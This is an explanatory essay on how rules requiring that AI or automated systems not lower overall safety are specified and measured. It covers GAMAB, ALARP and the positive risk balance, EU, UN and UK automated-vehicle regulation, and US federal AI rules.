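# Requiring AI use not to lower overall safety: how the rule is specified and measured

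## What the rule says and the older safety rules behind it

A no-less-safe rule requires that total harm with an AI system in use be no greater than it would be without that system. Legislators have written such rules for driverless vehicles. The question of whether a system increases harm also comes up wherever software makes or supports decisions on which lives depend, such as in cockpits, hospital wards and emergency call centres. Few people object to the principle, but it is hard for an inspector to check because "no greater harm" can mean several things, and a system may meet the rule under one meaning and fail it under another.

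Safety engineers met this difficulty long before AI, on railways and in coal mines among other places, and most of the vocabulary is theirs.

### Hazard, risk and exposure

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a live cable or a program that fails to recognise a cardiac arrest from a caller's description. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bodies' definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

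A statement of risk has to give both the harm and its likelihood. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a primer from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a worker in Great Britain, whose yearly risk of a fatal accident at work is below one in 100,000. The number would be meaningless if readers didn't know it referred to fatal accidents, and mentioning fatal accidents alone wouldn't tell them how likely one is.

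A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone, so Nolte and colleagues break the probability of harm into three parts: how often a fault shows itself, how much time the system spends where the fault could hurt someone, and how likely it is that someone or something brings the situation under control. For example, a driverless car that brakes too late does no damage on an empty road but becomes dangerous when a pedestrian is near, and even then the pedestrian may jump clear.

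Exposure is the amount of activity over which harm is counted, such as miles, flight hours, calls or patients. Ten crashes in a thousand miles is a far higher rate than ten in a billion. Vehicle engineers also use the word more narrowly. STRMTG, the French state's technical service for cableways and guided transport, uses it in its *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) to mean the share of operating time that a vehicle spends in a given situation.

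The same guide defines residual risk as the risk that remains after preventive and protective measures. This risk never reaches zero for a machine in open traffic. Nolte and colleagues distinguish an absolute notion of safety, under which no risk is tolerable, from a relative one, under which a sufficiently low risk is. Engineers mostly mean the relative notion, while dictionaries, and probably much of the public, lean towards the absolute one. This difference causes confusion, and a regulation based on the absolute notion could keep automated vehicles off the road entirely. A no-less-safe rule follows the relative notion because it accepts some residual risk and uses a comparison to decide how much.

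### The rule as an inequality

In symbols, the rule is

R(with AI) ≤ R(without AI) + m

where R is total risk and m is a margin, the largest worsening that still counts as "no worse". In the simplest version, one calculates R by taking each kind of harm, multiplying its frequency per unit of exposure by a weight for its severity, and adding up the results.

An invented example shows how much this leaves open. An ambulance control room has 60 serious harms a year from missed emergencies, calls in which staff did not realise how ill the patient was. The managers bring in an AI that listens to calls and flags likely emergencies, and the harms from missed emergencies fall to 45 a year. But the AI also raises false alarms, which send the nearest ambulance to someone who does not need it while another patient waits. These cause 10 new serious harms a year. The total still falls from 60 to 55, so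 the room passes with m set at zero.

It passes if all serious harms count equally. If a false-alarm harm counts w times as much as a missed-emergency harm, the new total is 45 + 10w, which exceeds 60 when w is above 1.5. The inequality doesn't determine w, so someone has to choose it.

A change in exposure can also reverse the result. Suppose the room took 100,000 calls in the year before the AI and 80,000 in the year after. Harms per thousand calls would then have risen from 0.60 to about 0.69, even though the yearly count fell.

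R(without AI) is harder still to estimate, because nobody observes it once the AI is running. Last year's 60 serves as an estimate of what would have happened this year without the AI. If the service also bought new ambulances, and these alone would have lowered the figure to 52, then a result of 55 means the AI made things worse. R(with AI) has to describe how the room actually works, including how call-takers may come to rely on the software or ignore it.

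The sign of m is a policy choice. A margin of 5 would allow the room up to 65 harms. A margin of minus 10 would require an improvement to 50 or fewer, and the room would fail. Statisticians need margins for a different reason. They can only estimate both sides of the comparison.

### Three readings of "do no harm"

People who say that an AI must "do no harm" may mean any of three standards, and the control room example shows how much they differ.

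Under the strictest rule, *no new harm*, nobody who would have been unhurt without the AI may suffer serious harm. The harm to the ten false-alarm victims violates this rule. Even removing every false alarm might not be enough to satisfy it. Suppose the AI catches 22 emergencies that the staff used to miss, but the room now misses 7 that the staff used to catch. Missed emergencies still fall from 60 to 45, but seven people are harmed whom the old arrangement would have protected.

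*No worse hazard* is a milder rule that requires that no single hazard cause more harm than before. The seven newly missed callers do not breach it, since harm from missed emergencies fell overall, but the false alarms do, because that hazard rose from 0 to 10.

*No worse total* looks only at the sum, and 55 is less than 60.

A system that causes no new harm cannot make any hazard worse, and a system that makes no hazard worse cannot raise the total. Neither implication holds in reverse, so the no-less-safe rule, as written in the inequality, is the weakest of the three.

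The argument for the weakest standard is that stricter ones lead to more deaths. A service that rejects the AI because of the false alarms has five more seriously harmed patients every year, and they are no less harmed because nobody can name them in advance. The argument against it is that a good total can hide an intolerable risk. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at the car supplier Bosch, imagines an automated car that is too likely to misclassify highway construction workers, and so to hit them. Because so much of the highway has nobody working on it, these collisions would be rare and would hardly show in the statistics. Burton thinks that courts and society would probably not tolerate them.

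*No worse hazard* would catch Burton's car, but its answer depends on how finely the hazards are divided. If missed emergencies and false alarms are counted together as "wrong dispatch decisions", the control room passes, 55 against 60. If the calls are split by district, hour and type of illness, almost any new system will be worse somewhere, if only by chance. One solution is to check both combined and separate hazards without requiring improvement in every category. Under ASEMS's *Risk Acceptance* (2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, a project may accept the risks of its identified accidents only after doing all that is reasonably practicable to reduce them, "individually and in total".

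The term "reasonably practicable" comes from one of four older rules for deciding when a dangerous technology is safe enough. The rules differ in what they compare the technology with.

### GAMAB: at least as good as the existing system

GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". French law has "equivalent" in place of "good", hence the newer acronym GAME. The obligation reached urban guided transport, meaning metros and trams, through article 5 of a decree of 9 May 2003, which STRMTG quotes in an earlier guide, and a decree of 30 March 2017 now carries it. Under the current text, which STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) reproduces and explains, a new system or a modified part of an old one must give passengers, staff and third parties an overall level of safety at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of comparable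 systems. So:

R(new system) ≤ R(comparable existing system)

The comparison is with earlier systems, but the decree also requires designers to account for progress in technical standards and for operating experience. A tram that is only as safe as one from 1990 should therefore not pass.

The word "globally" allows a designer to make up for a weak component with a stronger one elsewhere, or with stricter operation and maintenance. STRMTG sets two limits on this, and both are relevant to what "total" should cover. Designers may not use gains on individual accidents, such as trains striking pedestrians, to make up for a shortfall on collective ones, such as derailments and fires. STRMTG cites the gravity of collective accidents and the public aversion to them. Designers also may not claim credit for passengers who switch from cars to the safer tram. Those passengers are safer, so this exclusion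 can block a project that would reduce deaths across a whole city. But almost any tram looks safe compared with car travel, and STRMTG argues that counting these passengers would inevitably lower the safety of future guided systems.

France has since extended the rule to driverless road transport. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) still allows no credit for switching from ordinary road travel but drops the paragraph on collective accidents. It also requires the reference system to have at least two years in service with a good record, and equivalence to a system with unsatisfactory safety does not count. Burton points out that a manufacturer could call automated driving a fundamentally new technology that replaces no earlier system, in which case GAMAB would have no earlier system to compare it with. The French code allows a dedicated safety study where no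 comparable system exists.

The rule is less numerical than the inequality makes it look. STRMTG considers a purely quantitative demonstration unsuitable for a complete rail system, given the number and complexity of the factors, and wants designers to show conformity with recognised standards where they exist. A related German rule, *mindestens gleiche Sicherheit* ("at least the same safety"), is narrower. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as a rule for waivers, under which anyone who departs from accepted practice must argue explicitly that safety is no lower.

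Unlike some other rules, GAMAB lets a new system be only as safe as existing ones. A control room whose harms stayed at 60 would satisfy it, even if a cheap change could have saved twenty people. It also lets a very dangerous activity stay that way as long as every comparable system is just as bad.

### Minimum endogenous mortality: a fixed ceiling

Minimum endogenous mortality, in Koopman's summary, requires that a technical system not create a significant risk compared with the risks that already exist, so that it adds very little to the population's death rate. The rule does not compare the new system with the one it replaces.

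The numbers in common use come from the European railway standard EN 50126. Its starting point is the age group with the lowest death rate, roughly ages 5 to 15, for which the standard assumes 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year in developed countries, or two in ten thousand. A new system may add about a twentieth of that, on the reasoning that each person lives among some twenty technical systems at once:

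R(new system) ≤ (2 × 10⁻⁴) / 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

That is one death a year for every 100,000 people whom the system puts at risk.

Suppose the control room's ten false-alarm harms are all deaths. If the room serves a million people, the AI is exactly at the ceiling. If it serves half a million, the AI is at twice the ceiling and fails. If it serves two million, the AI is at half the ceiling and passes. The calculation leaves out the fifteen patients a year whom the AI spares, so these results would be the same if it spared nobody.

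A fixed ceiling therefore allows safety to decline. An operator could replace an excellent railway with a less safe one and stay below 10⁻⁵, although GAMAB would forbid that replacement. The ceiling can also rule out a large improvement. Road crashes in the European Union kill about 45 people per million inhabitants a year, more than four times the ceiling, so a driverless fleet that halved that toll would still be at more than twice the limit. The ceiling does protect individuals, because no amount of benefit to other people can justify raising one person's risk above it.

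### "As low as reasonably practicable": the cost of doing better

This rule, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), comes from *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* (1949), in which the British Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. Owners are excused only if they show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

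HSE, whose inspectors apply the test, expresses it as a ratio. An employer may leave out a safety measure only if

sacrifice / benefit of the risk reduction > k

where k is greater than 1, and greater still when the initial risk is high. HSE has no formula for k and expects people to argue it case by case. It does rule out some arguments. An employer's inability to pay is irrelevant, and so is the fact that a less protective option would be much cheaper. In everyday cases hardly anyone works out the ratio, because following recognised good practice normally settles the matter.

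ALARP compares a system's risk with what further measures could achieve. Suppose a ten-second check by a second call-taker would prevent eight of the ten false-alarm harms for the price of one modest salary. The control room, at 55 harms, would then satisfy the no-less-safe rule but fail ALARP until it got down to 47. Burton similarly argues that, for cars, beating the average driver may not be enough if good engineering practice could achieve much better results.

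HSE also has an established way of handling new hazards created by a safety measure. Its example is the scaffold fan, a projecting screen that shields passers-by from falling objects but puts the scaffolders who erect it at risk of a fall. Because falling from a height is a different hazard, the employer must reduce that risk separately as far as practicable, and may not simply offset it against the benefit to the public. If the scaffolders' risk is still greater than the public's after both have been properly controlled, the employer should not put up the fans. In the control room, this means working on false alarms separately and then comparing the risks that remain. This approach is stricter than *no worse total* and looser than *no worse hazard*, and it may be the most sensible of those in the four rules.

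In British practice ALARP works between two limits. Above the upper limit a risk is unacceptable, and below the lower one it is broadly acceptable. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that a risk between the limits is tolerable only if it is ALARP. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, traces the scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE's 2001 *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggested an upper limit of a one in 1,000 risk of death per year for workers and one in 10,000 for the public, with a lower limit of one in a million for both. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind these regions.

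The ALARP test, too, can allow safety to fall from one year to the next, which other rules forbid. HSE lets employers relax safety controls when circumstances change, provided the remaining risk is still as low as reasonably practicable. It also accepts that an old plant may lawfully run at a higher risk than a new one, since refitting is expensive.

### Positive risk balance: less harm than human driving

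The rule closest to current AI regulation comes from a commission that the German transport minister appointed in 2016, with Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, in the chair. Its report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules. Under rule 2, licensing an automated driving system is unjustifiable unless the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission also calls a positive balance of risks. As a formula:

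R(automated driving) < R(human driving)

Like GAMAB, Rule 2 compares a system with existing practice, but it requires an improvement, so a system that is only as safe as existing practice fails. The rule does not specify how large the reduction in harm must be. It also does not specify whether the human driver used for comparison is average or careful, a point that the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses. The word "promises" makes the test a forecast, since a licensing authority has to decide before it can know whether harm will occur.

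Rule 3 adds that technologically unavoidable residual risks do not rule out automated driving if the balance of risks is fundamentally positive. The driverless fleet that halves road deaths would therefore satisfy the German rule, even though it fails the fixed ceiling of minimum endogenous mortality.

Burton compares requiring only a positive balance to "average utilitarianism", an ethics that looks only at the average result, and warns against reducing the German report to that. The commission qualified its rule with others. Rule 5 requires the technology to prevent accidents wherever practically possible, which is close to ALARP. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another in an unavoidable accident, though it says general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

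On that last concession, the commission thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be compatible with the German constitution if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people who can't be identified beforehand but is in everyone's interest when the decision is made. The commission was writing about crash behaviour and did not make this a condition for licensing, but the same reasoning applies to the control room. If any caller might be among the ten false-alarm victims, each caller has reason to prefer 55 harms to 60. If all ten live in an outlying district with a single ambulance, people there may be worse off than before, and the lower total gives them no reason to accept the change.

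## How vehicle regulators have written the rule

The German commission was advising a minister, and its call for "a diminution in harm" did not give inspectors a standard to test a vehicle against. The European Union, the United Nations and the United Kingdom have since written legal texts for approving driverless vehicles. All three compare the vehicle with human driving, but they differ over which human driver to compare it with, who decides what is safe enough, and how much to rely on numbers.

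### The European Union: the manufacturer sets the criterion

A vehicle model needs type approval, an official certificate that it meets the technical rules, before its maker can sell it in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets these rules for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area (such as shuttles and robotaxis) or on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

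The no-less-safe rule appears here in the definition of "unreasonable risk", which a vehicle must be free of. Article 2 defines it as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. In the inequality, the baseline is comparable human driving and the margin m is zero, so the definition, unlike the German rule, does not require vehicles to be safer than the baseline.

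An annex requires evidence that the system will not raise risk overall, and also that it will not raise risk in any safety-relevant scenario. This combines *no worse total* with something close to *no worse hazard*. Burton's imagined car, which is too likely to hit highway construction workers, might pass the overall comparison but would fail in a roadworks scenario. The regulation names roadworks among the things a system must detect and respond to. Beyond a minimum set of scenarios, however, manufacturers generate their own, so they have a good deal of influence over how finely the risk is divided.

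Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the manufacturer "shall define the acceptance criteria" for residual risk. It must take account of accident data, data on competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art in technology, each where available. The approval authority then inspects the criteria and the test results, makes spot checks and can order its own tests. If it grants approval, the residual risk is legally deemed acceptable, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout the system's life.

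The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, objected to this division of responsibility in the Commission's draft. Its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* (2022) argued that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety, that serious injuries should count as well as deaths, and that the minimum should become stricter over time. Point 7.1.1 as adopted still leaves the level to the manufacturer, and the one figure attached to it counts only deaths.

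### The figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

That figure is in a footnote, which suggests that a criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" when automated systems enter the market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. This is one death in ten million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day, or about 5.5 million hours a year, would kill someone about once every 22 months.

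The figure has very little legal force. The same footnote lets a manufacturer use other metrics and methods if they demonstrate an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar services. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, confirms this. It calls the figure only one example and states that the regulation prescribes no particular criterion or metric. A manufacturer may use any metric, such as the rate of deaths, injuries or collisions, or the energy of impact, provided it can show that use of the system "does not decrease the safety level" compared with similar services in the same environment. The guidance is itself voluntary. An addendum with the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) adds nothing on this point, and the Commission did not change point 7.1.1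 or its footnote when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

A manufacturer therefore does not break the law merely because its vehicles exceed 10⁻⁷, and meeting the figure does not guarantee approval. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that the figure comes from aggregate accident data, which mix careful drivers with everyone else, so it does not reflect careful driving or the state of the art, two of the things manufacturers are to consider under point 7.1.1. They suggest that a manufacturer could compensate by setting a stricter threshold.

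How strict the rule is depends on its unit as well as its number. In ten million hours, a shuttle averaging 15 km/h covers 150 million kilometres and a truck averaging 80 km/h covers 800 million. At the same hourly rate, the shuttle may kill more than five times as many people per kilometre as the truck. The guidance lets a manufacturer count by distance or by trip instead, and a manufacturer with a free choice might prefer whichever unit makes its vehicle look safest.

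The manufacturer also chooses the similar service to compare against and has to estimate its current risk. Ciuffo and colleagues offer a conceptual table that pairs shuttles with buses, robotaxis with taxis, hub-to-hub vehicles with trucks, and valet parking with ordinary parking. If no truly comparable data exist, the regulation does not require the manufacturer to use data that aren't comparable. If the data are too coarse for an accurate calculation, the manufacturer may propose an evaluation based on expert judgement, so the "acceptance criterion" could be an argument without a firm number.

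An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), used a different figure with a different origin. Its indicative target was at most 10⁻⁹ hazardous errors per hour, "derived from the minimum endogenous mortality risk". The draft does not show the calculation, but the target is probably that rule's usual ceiling of 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

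The change from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ is not a hundredfold relaxation, because most hazardous errors presumably kill nobody. More importantly, the 2021 draft based its number on a fixed ceiling on the risk that a technology may add to people's lives, while the final footnote based its number on the deaths that road traffic already causes. Europe's road traffic kills people at more than four times the fixed ceiling, so a comparison with existing traffic is a far easier test for a driverless fleet to pass.

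A single figure may not suit every vehicle. Junietz, Steininger and Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the testing company TÜV SÜD, looked at the risks that people accept in other fields and applied them to road traffic. They concluded that the acceptable risk varies with the group of people concerned and with the share of automated vehicles on the road.

### Firm numbers for single manoeuvres

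The EU regulation is much stricter about what a vehicle must do from one second to the next. For example, when another road user cuts into its lane, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever

TTC ≥ v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

TTC, the time to collision, is the number of seconds before the vehicle and the other road user would meet if neither changed speed. Under the regulation, it is measured when the other road user is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The closing speed is v, and β is the hardest braking the European Commission assumes, 6 m/s² for an ordinary car. The vehicle has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking and τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the formula gives 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds.

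If a car cuts in two seconds before a collision would occur, the automated vehicle must therefore avoid it, provided the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. If only one second remains, the formula does not require it to. A vehicle with standing passengers may not brake as hard for a car that cuts in, so its threshold at the same speed is 3.63 seconds.

Engineers can check compliance with such a rule on a test track, without waiting for data on deaths. But the rule includes no estimate of deaths and no comparison with human drivers. A vehicle that obeys it perfectly will still hit some of the cars that cut in too late, and the number of collisions depends on how often people cut in that late.

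For valet parking, the European Commission has gone further and required vehicles to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path in the direction of driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026, also limits these self-parking vehicles to 30 km/h. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the criteria for passing the tests.

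So hitting a pillar breaks the rule even if a human driver would have hit it too. An absolute rule is probably workable in a car park because a slow car can nearly always stop in time, which isn't true of a car at motorway speed. A scheme for small production runs had limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year in the EU, and the Commission also wanted stricter requirements before it allowed self-parking cars in unlimited numbers.

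### The United Nations: a careful driver and a safety case

Many countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals under a 1958 Geneva agreement, based on common technical regulations. A forum under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes these regulations. At its session of 22–26 June 2026, the forum adopted the text of UN Regulation 185 on automated driving systems (UNECE, 2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

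That vote did not bring the regulation into force, and as of early December 2026 it binds nobody. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months from then to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do so, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force the same day. Even then, it will not apply in countries that have objected or have given notice that they do not intend to apply it from that date.

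A companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries that belong to a separate 1998 agreement. According to the session reports collected with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the working party sent both texts forward for a vote in June 2026. The United States intended to publish the global text for public comment, and China described a national regulation that builds on it with more detailed provisions.

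The British transport ministry quotes the central sentence of Regulation 185 from the draft. As a "general concept", the system must be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". As an inequality:

R(automated driving) ≤ R(competent and careful human driving)

A baseline of competent and careful drivers is stricter than the one in the EU's definition of unreasonable risk, which refers simply to a manually driven vehicle. Ordinary traffic includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and leaving them out of the baseline lowers the risk that the machine has to match. But nobody keeps separate accident statistics for competent and careful drivers, so the stricter baseline is also harder to measure.

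The regulation deals with this difficulty mainly through checks on how the manufacturer works. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning organised processes for finding and controlling risks during design and after sale. It must also present a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on its vehicles in service. According to UNECE, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the two texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

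Under the EU's own regulation, the authority audits a manufacturer's safety management system by examining whether its processes, training and tools are effective and whether staff follow them. If the system passes, the authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer cannot get approval for the vehicle without a valid certificate.

The argument for this approach is that nobody can list in advance everything that happens on a public road, so a vehicle could pass any fixed set of tests and still be dangerous. One objection is that manufacturers write the safety cases for their own products. Some respondents to a British government inquiry complained that the approach relied too much on these cases without enough independent scrutiny, and thought that driver licensing and medicines regulation compared favourably. Much will depend on how demanding the authorities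 are, and in 2026 the UN working party was still drafting guidance meant to help them interpret the regulation consistently.

### The United Kingdom: two tests in one Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The minister must write the principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain will be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026).

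An automated fleet can pass either of these tests and fail the other. Suppose ordinary drivers cause 10 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres and careful drivers cause 6. A fleet that causes 8, and replaces a billion kilometres of ordinary driving, makes the roads safer by cutting serious injuries from 100 to 80, but it is still less safe than careful drivers. Another fleet causes only 6, which matches careful drivers. If its rides are so cheap that people travel 1.8 billion kilometres instead of one billion, serious injuries rise from 100 to 108.

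An individual vehicle does not have to meet either result to be authorised. It must be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally, and the minister must have "particular regard" to the principles when judging whether it is. The minister considers the two results again when monitoring the whole fleet and reporting on it each year.

The choice of a careful and competent driver followed a long argument. In 2022 the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, described three possible standards:

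- as safe as a competent and careful driver;
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault;
- safer, overall, than the average driver.

The people the Commissions consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else, and the Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

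The Department for Transport's 2026 draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The department's main reason is that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. When it asked what driving above that level would look like, many respondents gave examples, such as detecting hazards earlier, that others had already called careful and competent. A higher standard could also add to the UN requirements and delay vehicles that might save lives.

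Many people had asked for a higher standard. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* summary of responses covers 80 replies to a call for evidence in 2025, 65 of them from organisations. Several respondents argued that the public expects far more of automated vehicles than of human drivers, and compared the vehicles with trains and aircraft. Others thought the human benchmark unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. But companies in the industry called a higher standard unrealistic and impossible to measure, and one respondent feared that overcautious vehicles would provoke human drivers into driving aggressively. A DG Cities survey of public attitudes gives some support to those who wanted a higher standard, since it found that going beyond careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public acceptance.

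The critics have a good point about ambition, but they have not shown how an examiner would tell whether the higher standard had been met. Until someone does, raising the standard might change little in practice.

### The case against a numerical target

A respondent to the call for evidence and a member of the public at a government workshop both suggested a target, which would be one way to define a higher standard. For instance, it could require vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to be as safe as the safest few per cent of human drivers. Other respondents wanted clear thresholds that would be meaningful to regulators and the public. Insurers also stood to benefit from a clear definition of acceptable risk.

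The government declined, and its first reason is a shortage of evidence. Britain has no large driverless fleets, and the Department for Transport does not expect trials and pilots to produce enough data for statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. This is hard to dispute, since a pilot fleet of 100 vehicles running ten hours a day would need about 27 years to log ten million hours, the time in which the EU's indicative rate allows one death.

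The department also sees no satisfactory benchmark. Safety differs from one type of road to another, and there may be too little local data for a comparison. Official statistics may not capture the full range of collisions, and data collection problems in some police forces have made the regional figures less reliable. A badly chosen benchmark could also be so high that no vehicle meets it.

Finally, deaths and injuries are lagging measures, so a minister deciding whether to authorise a vehicle cannot yet know how many people it will hurt.

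These are strong reasons not to make a number the condition of entry, but much weaker reasons to have no number at all. The minister must still judge every year whether roads are safer than they would otherwise be, and that judgement needs a benchmark, so the government has only postponed the problem. It already uses lagging measures for other targets, such as the one it adopted in January 2026 to cut deaths and serious injuries on British roads by 65% by 2035. It could have set a similar target for automated vehicles, to be reviewed once enough of them were on the road, without requiring any evidence on the day of authorisation. Without such a target, a fleet that prevents a single injury a year could count as an improvement.

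The shortage of data also affects the EU's approach. The EU asks the manufacturer for a criterion and accepts simulation and expert judgement as part of the proof. Asking for a criterion at least makes the manufacturer state its target, but a precise figure based on uncertain assumptions may look more reliable than it is.

### Judging a vehicle by how it drives

The British draft describes good driving instead of setting a number. Respondents and workshop participants had found it easy to say what careful and competent drivers do, but much harder to say how often they crash. The department sorted their answers into five themes: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions.

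Most of the ten draft principles follow from these themes. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, respond early to hazards, adapt its driving to the road and weather, and behave predictably. It should interact safely with other people, especially those most at risk, and with the emergency services. It should drive itself only within the limits of its design. The other two principles cover how risk is shared among groups of road users (principle 6) and whether vehicles and data are suitable for British roads (principle 10).

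Officials have started to turn such descriptions into tests. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle certification agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, at first to assess vehicles for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more exact definition of a careful and competent driver for automated lane keeping. This would be someone good enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners, a level of skill that examiners already know how to recognise.

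Behaviour has advantages as a standard because an examiner can observe it before anyone gets hurt, and a regulator can use it after a crash to decide whether the vehicle drove badly enough to deserve a penalty. It can also reveal dangers that totals don't show. A vehicle that passes too close to cyclists fails the first time an examiner notices, even if it has never hit one. Behaviour can be measured too, and one model proposed in the British replies scores a vehicle on speed, space, surprise and consequence.

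But the Act is about safety, so the draft relies on good driving to produce safety. The Department for Transport reasons that vehicles that each behave like a careful and competent driver will together be as safe as such drivers, and that road safety will therefore improve, though either inference could be wrong.

A short driving test works for people because examiners can infer a lot from it. Someone who recognises and stops for one pedestrian will almost certainly recognise the next. Examiners cannot make the same inference about software. Burton's car, for example, could drive well in every test that included no construction workers. The department expects automated vehicles to drive differently from people at times and perhaps to introduce different risks.

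In the Joint Research Centre's guidance on the EU regulation, Ciuffo and colleagues group the general performance requirements with the scenario tests, because a manufacturer can check both against explicit demands. They warn that a system that meets those demands may still be unsafe in situations no requirement covers, or may fall short under unusual conditions. They therefore treat residual risk as a separate matter that needs its own methods. Britain's principles alone do not provide a similar safeguard, but the UN regulation may do so if it comes into force, because manufacturers would have to present a safety case at type approval before the minister applied the principles.

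Examining a single vehicle cannot show whether careful vehicles will make roads safer. The fleet in the earlier example drove as safely as careful people do, but injuries still rose because cheap rides led to more travel. Other drivers may also respond badly to a cautious automated vehicle. The department cites the crash record of Waymo, an American robotaxi operator, to show that automated vehicles can be safer than the average driver. That record is useful evidence of Waymo's results on American roads, but it cannot show whether a high score on the British list of behaviours predicts few crashes.

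Examiners may also reject safe vehicles if they expect them to drive too much like humans. A vehicle might brake earlier than any human would, or take a line through a junction that looks odd to an examiner, and be safer as a result.

A vehicle's behaviour is therefore a sensible basis for deciding whether to allow its deployment, but it is weak evidence that the roads will become safer. Some respondents proposed an approach that allows for this. Before deployment, officials would check whether the developer had followed good practice in design, testing and safety engineering. After deployment, they would compare the vehicles with human drivers as data from real journeys accumulated.

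## General AI rules that set duties but no safety threshold

Vehicle regulators know roughly which harms to count, because bad driving causes crashes. A rule covering every government use of AI has no common measure of harm. US federal agencies use AI to detect invasive bullfrogs, assess veterans' risk of suicide and help staff look up information, as Friedler and Selbst point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025). The general AI rules of the US government and the European Union therefore prescribe steps that organisations must take, but largely let them decide how much harm is acceptable.

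### Which federal uses count as "high-impact"

The main American rule is memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It applies to nearly all federal agencies but not to national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from its risk management practices.

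Those practices are compulsory only for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, access to jobs, housing and government services, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

OMB lists fifteen categories that it presumes to be high-impact. They include safety-critical functions of emergency services and traffic control, robots and vehicles that could seriously injure someone, medical diagnosis and treatment, and federal hiring. An agency official can rebut the presumption by sending a written explanation to the agency's chief AI officer, and OMB sees the explanation only if it asks. Under the previous memo, only the chief AI officer could rebut the presumption, and the officer needed a documented risk assessment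 and had to tell OMB within 30 days.

The words "principal basis" matter most for AI that advises people. Suppose a federal agency ran the ambulance control room, where software flags likely emergencies and a call-taker decides what to send. Although OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it, the agency could argue that the call-taker's judgement, not the flag, is the principal basis for the decision. If that argument succeeded, none of the compulsory practices would apply to the software, even though it can delay an ambulance.

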